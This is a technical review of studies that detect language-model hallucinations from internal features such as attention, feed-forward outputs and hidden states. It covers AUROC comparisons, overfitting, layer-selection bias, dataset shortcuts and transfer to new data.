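Attention weights are not part of the sum that makes up a hidden state, so they are more likely to add new information. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) treats tokens as nodes in a graph and links two tokens if any head gives the connection a weight above 0.05. Each link carries the weights from all heads, and each node carries the token's attention weights on itself. In one version, each node also carries the token's hidden state from layer 24.

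A graph neural network processes this input in rounds. In each round, it updates each token's vector using the average of the messages from every token that token attends to. Each message depends on the link's weights and on whether the sender is in the prompt or the answer. The network can therefore learn something close to a lookback ratio, as well as patterns that nobody specified.

The table gives AUROC. For Natural Questions and the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the detector classified single tokens generated by Llama-2-7B. For the other three datasets, it classified whole answers generated by Mistral-7B. The detector that uses only hidden states is a logistic regression.

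| Dataset | Hidden state | Attention graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Film roles | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Winobias | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Math | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

Combining the features helped on Winobias and mathematics and made little difference on film roles. On the two grounded tasks, the combined detector scored lower than either feature alone. Frasca and colleagues suggest that attention already contains most of the useful information when the source text is in the prompt, so the network mainly learned chance correlations from the hidden states. That is plausible, but the model and the unit of classification also differed between the types of task, and either could have contributed.

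Part of the graph network's improvement over hidden states could come from its being a more flexible classifier. No version of the network uses hidden states without attention features, so the comparison changes both the classifier and the input. On mathematics, a similar network that ignored the links between tokens reached 0.806, well above the logistic regression.

Frasca and colleagues also reran the original lookback ratio comparison with each response kept entirely in either the training data or the test data. This rules out the overlap that may have inflated Chuang and colleagues' hidden-state scores. The best hidden-state layer then scored 0.730 on Natural Questions and 0.713 on the summaries, compared with 0.719 and 0.744 for a tuned lookback detector. Hidden states no longer have the large lead they had on eight-token windows, though these new scores are for single tokens.

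### Importance scores can mislead

Some studies combine many features without removing any to see what changes. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had seven small models read answers that other models had written. They recorded 18 kinds of feature, including the length of the hidden state and of the feed-forward output at each layer, each head's attention to the source text, and the entropy of each head's attention weights. The best detector for each reading model had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, a set of grounded tasks.

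Attention features received over 88% of the total importance in a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. This is not strong evidence that attention holds most of the information, because attention features would receive roughly that share even if every input were equally useful. Singh and colleagues recorded two attention features for every head and only one or two other features for every layer. By their formula for the number of inputs, attention features make up about 85% to 96% of the total, depending on the model.

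Importance scores also don't show whether a feature is replaceable. If two features are nearly identical, the trees may divide the importance between them, even though removing either one would make no difference. To learn what feed-forward features add, Singh and colleagues would need to retrain the detector without them. They would also need to remove the features that come from outside the reading model, such as word overlap with the source and the output of an existing hallucination classifier.

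### Overfitting or redundancy?

Overfitting is the best explanation for the combined detectors that scored lower than one of their features alone. Adding a redundant feature to a well-trained detector should leave its score about the same. Snyder and colleagues' combined detector did worse than output probabilities alone, and the one Frasca and colleagues tested on grounded tasks did worse than either feature alone.

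Too large an input can make predictions worse. Miyazato and colleagues had about 3,100 training answers from CRAG-MM, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama's hidden states. Compressing the hidden states raised the AUROC of the best single layer from 0.755 to 0.857 for Llama, from 0.775 to 0.863 for Qwen and from 0.721 to 0.818 for Pixtral. Discarding most of the numbers in one feature thus helped far more than adding a second feature. The tool-call study had even more inputs per training answer.

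Adding inputs sometimes helps, though. On mathematics, Frasca and colleagues raised the score from 0.808 to 0.827 by giving their network hidden states from three layers instead of one. The effect of extra inputs probably depends on how much useful signal they add and how strongly training discourages memorisation.

Overfitting from large inputs explains EnsemHalDet's result less well, because each of its detectors received a short vector and the final classifier combined at most 10 predictions. Redundancy is a more likely explanation, alongside the problems with selecting heads. Head outputs feed into the hidden state, which has thousands of directions, so they may seldom cancel out completely. CH-Wang and colleagues' ensemble of detectors on 80 blocks also barely improved on the best single block.

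This would also explain why combining features worked so well for Yang and colleagues. Entropy reduces a distribution to one number, so entropies from three places can each contain information that the others lack, even though the full vectors may be largely redundant. Volodichev and colleagues, who usually gained from combining attention weights and hidden states, also used short inputs.

Combining features can protect against choosing the wrong one in advance, even when the combination doesn't beat the best single feature. In *CrossHallu* (2026), hidden states, attention and output probabilities each did best in some settings, depending on the model and on the language or subject of the test data. Combinations were more robust overall. Hidden states were strongest within one language, while attention and output probabilities more often matched or beat them across languages, especially when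 used together.

No study here has compared full attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states, both separately and together, using equal compression and the same simple classifier. Such a test could also include a control that shuffles the added feature among the answers before training. Shuffling keeps the number of inputs and their typical values but removes their connection to the labels. Any drop below the single-feature score would measure how much the extra inputs alone hurt performance, and the difference between the scores with the real and shuffled feature would measure what the added feature contributes.

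## Why do studies rank the components differently?

Studies often rank the components differently because they use the same name for different features, or take the features from different tokens and layers. These choices can change a detector's score by more than the usual gap between attention and feed-forward outputs. But some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) applied one procedure to five models, and the best feature changed from model to model.

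### The main comparisons side by side

| Study | Features compared | Tokens | Layers | Detector | Label | Metric | Best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | Attention output and feed-forward output (probably), output probabilities | End of prompt | Last | Small neural network | String match | AUROC | Feed-forward, narrowly ahead of attention |
| Beigi and colleagues | Attention output, feed-forward output, hidden state | End of prompt | All | Convolutional network | Right or wrong answer | Accuracy | Feed-forward on facts, attention on reading |
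| CH-Wang and colleagues | Attention output, and either feed-forward output or hidden state | Whole response | All | Logistic regression | Human marks | F1 | Feed-forward, narrowly |
| Chuang and colleagues | Lookback ratio, hidden state | Marked stretches or eight-token windows | All heads, but one layer's hidden state | Logistic regression | GPT-4o | AUROC | On windows, hidden state on the training task and lookback ratio on new tasks |
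| Wang and colleagues | Attention weights, feed-forward neurons, hidden state, token probabilities | Probably short windows | All heads, but only the last hidden state | Trained classifier | Factual or hallucinated | Accuracy | Attention weights in three of four tests |
| Miyazato and colleagues | Attention output, feed-forward output, hidden state | First and last | Learned selection | Four-layer network | GPT-4o-mini | AUROC | Attention, narrowly ahead of feed-forward |
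| Yang and colleagues | Logit-lens entropies of attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state | One fixed rule | All | Logistic regression or small network | Right and wrong answers from datasets | AUROC | All three together |
| Noël and colleagues | Attention-graph measures, hidden state | Whole sequence for attention, three parts of the call for hidden state | All for attention, eight for hidden state | Decision trees or logistic regression for attention, neural network for hidden state | Match with reference call | AUROC | Depends on the model |
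| Suresh and colleagues, 2025 | One head's output, hidden state, output entropy | Last answer token | Best head, last hidden state | Linear | Match with reference answer | AUROC | Depends on the model |

Some findings appear to conflict only because studies use the same name for different features. Wang and colleagues got good results from "attention" on HaluEval using attention weights, while Beigi and colleagues got poor results on factual questions using attention outputs. These findings can both be true because they concern different features.

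Studies also disagree about feed-forward features. Wang and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons predicted correctness barely better than chance, although feed-forward outputs did well in several other studies. Their formula for these neurons may not match Llama-2. It widens the hidden state with one matrix and applies an activation function, whereas Llama-2 widens its input with two matrices and multiplies the results together. If their code follows the formula, the detector received values that Llama-2 never computes.

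The TriviaQA results from Snyder et al. and Beigi et al. are harder to reconcile, because both studies seem to have used the same two outputs from the end of the prompt. They used different models, layers, classifiers and metrics, and any of these differences could explain why only Beigi et al. found attention to be a much weaker predictor.

Two studies of tool calls also reach opposite conclusions about output probabilities. Noël and colleagues found that token log-probability did far worse than hidden states on all five models where they scored both. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) reports that log-probability, token entropy and disagreement among samples all beat a hidden-state detector on Qwen2.5-7B in four conditions, including normal use and two kinds of attack. In one condition, entropy scored 0.782 and the hidden state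 0.575. The detector was trained on normal calls, which may explain its poor results under attack but not those in normal use. The two studies used different models, so neither result refutes the other.

### One procedure, five models

Suresh and colleagues' 2025 results show how much the comparison can depend on the model alone. They trained one linear detector on the last layer's hidden state and another on the output of the best attention head, which they chose using validation data. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over two closed-book question sets and one reasoning set.

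| Model | Output entropy | Best head | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.777 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.786 | 0.812 | 0.852 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.884 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.697 | 0.666 | 0.661 |

Hidden states are the best predictor on three models, but all three belong to the early Llama family. The best predictor is an attention head on Gemma-2B and output entropy on Llama-3.1-8B. A hidden state from an earlier layer might have done best on those two models as well, so the results are stronger evidence that rankings vary than that hidden states are weak predictors on newer models.

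The answers used for training can also reverse a ranking. Suresh and colleagues tested detectors on answers that Llama-7B sampled at random. When the detectors were trained only on the model's most likely answers, output entropy scored highest (0.843), followed by attention head (0.782) and hidden state (0.758). When the training data also included sampled answers, hidden state scored highest (0.888), followed by attention head (0.865) and output entropy (unchanged at 0.843).

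### Which tokens the detector uses

Wang and colleagues gave a detector all their features at once and changed only how it selected tokens. The table shows the detector's accuracy for Llama-2-7B. The results for Vicuna-7B are within 0.03 of these values.

| Tokens | News summaries | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, pooled | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| First token | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Last token | 0.53 | 0.51 |
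| Each token separately | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Two-token windows | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Four-token windows | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Eight-token windows | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Using four-token windows instead of pooled tokens raised accuracy on the summaries by 0.33, more than most differences between components. Pooling can hide an error that affects only a few words, while a window keeps it separate from the rest of the answer.

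However, some of that increase may come from a change in what counts as a test item. Wang and colleagues list 508 of Llama-2's 1,000 summaries as hallucinated, but their single-feature results imply that only about a quarter of the test items were wrong. The items were therefore probably windows, most of which contain no error even in a hallucinated summary. If the accuracy of 0.85 was also measured on windows, calling every window correct would give an accuracy of about 0.75. This explanation fits HaluEval less well, because about half of the items in its single-feature tests were wrong.

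The first-token result also conflicts with that of Snyder and colleagues, whose internal features had an AUROC of about 0.7 at that position. The different metrics explain only part of the gap. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and half the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.7 allows an accuracy of about 0.64, well above 0.51.

Other evidence suggests that Wang and colleagues' first-token result is unusually poor. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* compares the best detectors that use only the prompt with the best that also use the answer. Using the answer raised AUROC on SQuAD by 0.005 to 0.108, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps, the gain reached 0.139. How much AUROC drops when a detector uses only the prompt thus depends on the task,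 and a ranking of components at the end of the prompt may not hold at the end of the answer.

### Choosing the best layer or head

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of component. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested hidden states from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.918 for the last layer, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.952 for the best layer in each case. Wang and colleagues used only the last layer, so they may have underrated hidden states.

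The most useful layer varies between studies and datasets. Beigi and colleagues compared shallow, middle and deep groups of layers and got their best results from layers 13 to 17. In Yang and colleagues' data, the hidden state's entropy was sometimes most useful in early or middle layers on grounded tasks, but near the end of the network on TriviaQA. Fixing one layer in advance could therefore favour one dataset over another.

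Trying every layer creates a different problem, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose that every candidate has a true AUROC of 0.70 and that its test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best score will average about 0.72 among three candidates, 0.74 among 32 and 0.765 among 1,024. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads, so its best head would typically score more than 0.02 above its best layer even if every layer and head were equally good. Real layers and heads share information, which makes the effect smaller.

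Choosing on validation answers and scoring on separate test answers removes this bias. Suresh and colleagues did this for attention heads, but Matys and colleagues did not. Lee and colleagues checked their procedure by repeating the selection inside each set of training data, and found a bias of at most 0.010.

The bias can also favour hidden states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* picked the best of all layers for its hidden-state detector, but the best of three for attention entropy. However, the hidden state led by at least 0.3 on TruthfulQA, which is too large a gap for selection to explain.

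An experimenter can also combine several layers. Lee and colleagues trained a detector on each layer, picked the five best by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest), and averaged their predictions. The average scored 0.954, about the same as the best single layer.

### Does the classifier matter?

The main result of Lee and colleagues' EMNLP 2026 paper is that a simple linear detector was at least as good as more elaborate ones. They fed right and wrong answers from the datasets through each model and recorded the hidden state at the last token. Logistic regression on the best layer averaged 0.952. They compared it with 12 more complex designs, most of which they had built to test particular ideas. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth has no score for training and testing on the same dataset because it aligns one dataset's hidden states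 with another's.

Many of these designs also changed the features. One kept only 12 numbers describing how the hidden state's length changes across layers, so its low score is weak evidence about classifiers. A better-controlled test used the same hidden states as input to a logistic regression and a neural network with 256 hidden units. The two scored within 0.002 of each other in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

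Regularisation made a larger difference. It penalises large weights in the detector, which discourages the detector from memorising its training answers. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised logistic regression's score from 0.889 to 0.921 on the last layer and from 0.935 to 0.957 on the best layer. Features with many inputs usually need a stronger penalty than features with few, so a study that uses the same penalty for every feature could favour those with fewer inputs.

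Lee and colleagues attribute the success of linear detectors to a "mean shift", the difference between the average hidden state for wrong answers and the average for right ones. An answer's position along this one direction gives an AUROC of 0.834. Removing the direction leaves a linear detector at 0.499, but that is almost guaranteed because a linear detector has nearly nothing to use once the two averages are equal. Using other directions as well raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952, and most of that gain comes from accounting for how the hidden state's numbers vary together.

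These results may not carry over to answers a model writes itself. Lee and colleagues derived a mean-shift direction from supplied answers and applied it to Qwen2.5-7B's own answers, where it scored 0.477, no better than chance.

In other studies, the choice of classifier sometimes affects the score. Snyder and colleagues scored 0.72 on Falcon-40B's trivia answers with an eight-layer network, compared with 0.71 with their usual one. Yang and colleagues gained about 0.03 by replacing logistic regression with a small neural network. In the pre-generation study, a detector that learned which prompt tokens to rely on scored up to 0.231 higher than a linear detector that used their average.

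The choice of classifier may explain part of the best-known split between attention and feed-forward outputs. Beigi and colleagues tried a transformer in place of their convolutional network, using all the features together. The transformer's accuracy was 0.014 to 0.018 higher on factual questions, but 0.040 and 0.068 lower on the two reading tasks. They used only the convolutional network to compare individual features. Since the task affects which classifier is more accurate, repeating that comparison with the transformer could change the size of the split.

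*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) controls for a misleading pattern in the RAGTruth dataset and finds that leading detectors then do no better than supervised linear ones. This is another reason to include a simple baseline.

### Labels, metrics and reused scores

Changing the training label can improve a detector even when its features stay the same. The pre-generation study had each model answer a question ten times and used the share of wrong answers as the label, instead of labeling a single answer right or wrong. On SQuAD, this raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B.

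Accuracy can make output probabilities look worse than they are, because an untrained score may not be on the right scale for the threshold. In Beigi and colleagues' results, log-probability with a threshold of 0.5 had an accuracy of 0.453 on TriviaQA. Scaling the model's scores by a single number raised this to 0.543. Trained detectors learn a suitable scale from their labels, so part of their lead over untrained scores can come from calibration.

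Comparing baseline scores across studies also requires caution. ICR Probe, which compares attention with the hidden state's update, averaged 0.788 in Yang and colleagues' results but 0.578 in Lee and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues point out that ICR Probe was designed for answers the model generates, not ones supplied to it. Yang and colleagues say they ran every baseline on their own data, but all four of their ICR Probe scores for Gemma-2 match the original paper's to three decimal places. They may have copied those scores, so ICR Probe and their own detector might not have been tested on the same answers.

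### How large must a gap be?

Even a perfectly matched comparison can pick the wrong winner by chance. A formula published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982 estimates the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of the chance variation between test sets:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (R − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (W × R)

Here A is the AUROC, and W and R are the numbers of wrong and right answers. Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong answers both get higher risk scores than one random right answer. Q₂ is the chance that one random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than two random right ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

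For example, Snyder and colleagues' test set contained 2,000 of OPT-30B's birthplace answers, of which about 200 were right. For an AUROC of 0.72, Q₁ is 0.563 and Q₂ is 0.603, which gives a standard error of 0.016. The approximation treats the two classes differently, and swapping them gives 0.021, so about 0.02 is a fair estimate. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the standard error would be 0.011. The small number of right answers limits the precision, so adding more wrong answers would help little.

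The gap between two detectors has its own standard error:

SE of gap = SE × √(2 × (1 − r))

The number r is the correlation between the two detectors' AUROCs over repeated test sets. If each detector has a separate test set, r is 0 and the gap's standard error is about 0.028, so the gap would need to be about 0.055 to be significant at the 5% level.

Testing both detectors on the same answers gives a more precise comparison, because an unusually easy set of answers tends to raise both scores and leave the gap nearly unchanged. If r, the correlation between the two scores, is 0.8, the gap's standard error falls to 0.013. A gap of 0.025 would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but a gap of 0.01 still could. The feed-forward lead of about 0.16 on these birthplace questions is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test answers, though it could still come from a poor training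 run.

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the gap between two AUROCs varies by chance, without requiring r. The experimenter draws test answers at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the same draw, records the gap, and repeats this many times. Lee and colleagues ran paired bootstrap tests on datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples and found that averaging five layers beat the middle layer significantly in eight of nine cases, although the average gain was only 0.013. When a question has several answers, the experimenter should draw whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

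### The minimum design

To isolate the effect of the component, a study would at a minimum do the following:

1. Have each model write its own answers, and use the same answers and labels for every feature.
2. Record the full attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state at the same tokens in every layer. Attention weights and output probabilities need a separate comparison, because turning them into features involves further choices.
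3. Split the data by question into training, validation and test sets, so that no question appears in two of them.
4. Train logistic regression on each feature and tune its regularisation separately on the validation set. Choose the layer there too, from the same number of candidates for each feature.
5. Repeat the comparison at the end of the prompt and over the answer, on at least one closed-book task and one grounded task, with models from several families.
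6. Report the AUROC gap with a paired bootstrap interval, and repeat the training with different splits.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect the expected gap. With an AUROC near 0.72, an even split of right and wrong answers and a correlation of 0.8, about 2,000 test answers give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02. A gap of 0.01 requires about 8,000.

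## Do the rankings hold on new data and natural errors?

Rankings often change on new data, and no component transfers best in every test. In the most closely matched comparison, hidden states did best on a new dataset in the same language, while attention did slightly better in a new language. Rankings may also change when models write their own answers, because a detector can do well on ready-made answers by learning the typical wording of the wrong ones.

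### Shortcuts in the data

A detector can score well by recognising the topic or format of a prompt. RAGTruth, which has human labels, includes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses based on JSON data. In one example that Dubanowska and colleagues reproduce, the data list no WiFi at an Indian restaurant, but Llama-2-7B's description offers "free WiFi". Errors are so common in these descriptions that a detector can get a respectable score by flagging every response to a JSON prompt, without checking any of them against the data.

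A detector can also learn to recognize who wrote an answer instead of whether it is correct. Suppose people wrote a dataset's correct answers, such as "Berlin", and a language model wrote its wrong ones, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." A detector that counted words would separate the two perfectly, but it would miss the error when a model wrote only "Munich". Chuang and colleagues avoided HaluEval because it carries this risk.

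These shortcuts may help some components more than others. A full hidden state contains a lot of information about wording and format, so it could benefit more from the shortcuts than an entropy or an average probability would.

### ReDeEP and the JSON rule

Dubanowska and colleagues found the JSON shortcut while examining ReDeEP, a detector for grounded tasks with some of the best published results on RAGTruth. ReDeEP measures how much certain attention heads attend to the supplied text and how much the feed-forward blocks change the model's next-token prediction. More attention to the text lowers the risk score, and larger feed-forward changes raise it.

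ReDeEP measures a feed-forward block's effect as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the block. In line with the stored-facts hypothesis, it treats a large change, such as a shift from "no" to "free" before "WiFi", as a sign that the model's stored knowledge is overriding the text.

Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Their precision and recall figures imply a test set of 450 responses from Llama-2-7B, 150 for each task. Errors appear in 123 business descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 wrong responses (54.4%) and leaves 197 of the 224 right ones unflagged (87.9%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.712.

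| Model | JSON rule, all tasks | ReDeEP, all tasks | ReDeEP, business descriptions | ReDeEP, questions | ReDeEP, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.708 or 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 |

(The paper gives two values for the rule on Llama-3-8B.)

ReDeEP beats the rule by less than 0.05 on the full dataset and averages only 0.57 within a single task. Its high overall scores are therefore weak evidence that attention and feed-forward features can detect errors.

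The same shortcut is available to detectors that use hidden states, because a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last-layer hidden state recognised JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. SAPLMA, a 2023 detector of this kind, scored 0.704 on the full dataset, slightly below the JSON rule.

Within single tasks, a simple hidden-state detector beat ReDeEP on all three tasks with Llama-2-7B, scoring 0.638 to 0.690. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.875 on the question task, far above ReDeEP, but scored slightly below ReDeEP on the other two.

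Most detectors failed on new data. With Llama-2-7B, logistic regression trained on RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD, compared with 0.686 when trained on SQuAD itself. SAPLMA scored 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings still need tuning. On Dolly, another grounded dataset, it scored 0.622 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

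The logistic regression results may exaggerate the failure. In the transfer tests, the regression's AUROC almost always equals the average of the shares of wrong and right answers it classified correctly. This suggests that the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of risk scores. A detector that flagged nearly every answer could then score about 0.5, even if its risk scores ranked the answers well. The researchers also chose the layer for the regression by performance on the full RAGTruth dataset, which favours layers that recognise JSON.

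*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports much better transfer from RAGTruth. Its detectors use the hidden states of a separate model that reads the answers. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question-answering task, but lower on dialogue and summaries. Pooling tasks raised the RAGTruth score from a per-task average of 0.859 to 0.894, so recognising the task accounts for only a small part of the pooled score.

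### A test of 22 detectors

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that dataset faults explain much of the field's reported progress. In May 2026, they tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few of those methods on 11 other models. None of the methods isolates attention or feed-forward features, so the study can compare hidden states with output probabilities but cannot rank all the components.

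Their main control uses only text. It measures the word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. They flag a detector if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. They also shuffle the labels, which should bring the AUROC to about 0.5, and rerun one detector on answers the model writes itself.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The answers in HaluEval and TruthfulQA are ready-made, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify those in HaluBench and RAGTruth as freely generated.

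| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT (hidden states, trained) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA (hidden state, trained) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope (hidden states, no labels) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Log-probability statistics, trained | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Mean log-probability, untrained | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

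Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, DRIFT (unrelated to the DRIFT of Bhatnagar and colleagues), applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four depths. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

This is the study's strongest evidence that ready-made answers inflate scores. However, the model's own errors may also be harder to detect for other reasons, and the paper doesn't describe how the new answers were labelled. The researchers reran only DRIFT, so the result doesn't show whether the log-probability detector's score would fall as much or whether the two detectors would swap ranks.

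They conclude that only supervised detectors on upper-layer hidden states stay clearly above chance once these faults are controlled for. These detectors are SAPLMA and DRIFT, one of which is their own proposal. Both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench over 12 models. A version of DRIFT that joined the hidden states together instead of taking differences between layers averaged 0.883, so taking differences brought no benefit.

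The conclusion rests mainly on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beats the text control by only 0.04, so that result should be flagged under the study's own rule. The trained log-probability detector also scored above chance on both datasets, but no better than the text control. Hidden states beat the detector by 0.11 to 0.15, which supports the usual ranking of these two components. The text control's score on HaluBench is uncertain because it is 0.77 in the main results but about 0.50 in a diagram.

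SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also surprisingly low, given that a similar detector was almost perfect on it in the study of quantized models. An implementation fault or different prompts could explain the gap.

### Is RAGTruth really unsolved?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark on which every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57. But in their own results, a detector based on how hidden states vary between sampled answers scored 0.78. Volodichev and colleagues reached 0.855 to 0.880 with hidden states and attention weights, and the detectors in *Grounding Probes* did about as well.

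A mismatch between answers and labels could explain the difference. RAGTruth's human labels describe responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, but not from Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama-3.3-70B generated new responses and the labels still described the old ones, every detector would score close to chance. If it was instead given the old responses through forced decoding, the test didn't measure how well detectors find the model's own errors.

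DRIFT's transfer results have a similar problem. Its AUROC averages 0.504, about chance, over the 30 pairs of different training and test datasets. But in the same experiment, it scored only 0.640 when trained and tested on HaluEval, far below the 0.96 in the main results, so something other than the change of dataset must have lowered the scores.

The best transfer score was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe this as transfer between datasets of the same type, although they classify one as ready-made and the other as freely generated. HaluBench also includes examples from HaluEval, which could explain part of the score.

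### Changing only the component

*CrossHallu* tests more directly whether some components transfer better than others. Six models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic, and to HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 180 sampled answers.

The hidden-state features use two measures of how much the hidden state changes from one sampled layer to the next. The attention features apply the same two measures to attention weights, so both inputs have the same length. The output-probability features are statistics such as the model's lowest peak probability over the answer. The same small neural network learns from each set of features.

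The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models and both directions of transfer, calculated from the published scores.

| Training and test data | Hidden state | Attention | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, same language | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.643 |
| TruthfulQA, new language | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.578 |
| Arabic, same dataset | 0.680 | 0.584 | 0.608 |
| Arabic, new dataset | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.606 |
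| New language and new dataset | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.542 |

Hidden states keep their lead when only the dataset changes, but fall behind attention when the language changes. The language result depends heavily on Silma, an Arabic-focused model. Its hidden-state detectors scored 0.32 and 0.43 in the new language, while its attention detectors scored 0.71 and 0.64. Without Silma, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.592 for hidden states and 0.599 for attention.

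Silma's 0.32 is also well below chance, so the detector often ranked wrong answers above right ones. The patterns it had learned as signs of error in English were apparently more common in right answers in Arabic. A user could detect such a reversal with a few labelled answers in the new language, but without them would trust the wrong answers more than the right ones.

Hidden states' lead on new datasets is also uneven. They beat attention in seven of 12 cases, and some models gave very few right answers in the HalluScore tests. Judging by its F1 scores, Phi-4-mini got only about nine of its 206 test answers right, so reclassifying one or two could change its AUROC considerably.

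These features are also short summaries of change between layers. Full hidden states might transfer differently, and so might lookback ratios, which have a separate value for each attention head.

### Transfer in the other comparisons

Attention weights have a better record on grounded tasks. Chuang and colleagues' lookback ratios mostly transferred better than hidden states. Matys and colleagues' attention features did too, although the researchers chose the attention heads using test results, which helped. Both studies used the models' own answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the lookback ratio clearly beat the hidden state in only one of four transfers, and most scores were near chance.

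Hidden states also lose much of their advantage over output probabilities on new data. Orgad and colleagues, who also used the models' own answers, found that hidden-state detectors rarely beat the lowest logit on a new dataset. Seo and colleagues' hidden-state detector did slightly worse than one-word output probabilities on subjects absent from training.

There is less evidence on attention and feed-forward outputs. Beigi and colleagues tested transfer only with all their features combined, and CH-Wang and colleagues' transfer results don't separate the two outputs. *AURORA* compares features of the two blocks' weight changes after training on HaluEval. Its published averages imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 for attention and 0.70 for feed-forward on the three datasets it didn't train on. This modest advantage for attention may not apply to the outputs themselves.

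Several other rankings come from forced decoding, where the model is fed ready-made answers, including Yang and colleagues' comparison of three entropies, Volodichev and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, and the large lead of hidden states over attention entropy in the quantized models. These rankings may not hold for answers a model generates itself, since Lee and colleagues' mean-shift direction, derived from ready-made answers, failed on a model's own answers. A fair check would pair the same questions with ready-made answers and with the model's own, and train every feature's detector on both sets.

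How well a detector transfers to new data may depend as much on what it learns from its training data as on which component it uses. Volodichev and colleagues trained or tuned attention detectors on one of HaluBench's six sources and tested them on the others, using Qwen3-8B to read existing answers. RAUQ and INTRYGUE, two methods designed to need few or no labels, transferred to new sources. Other attention detectors, which picked particular heads or a particular layer on one source, did not.
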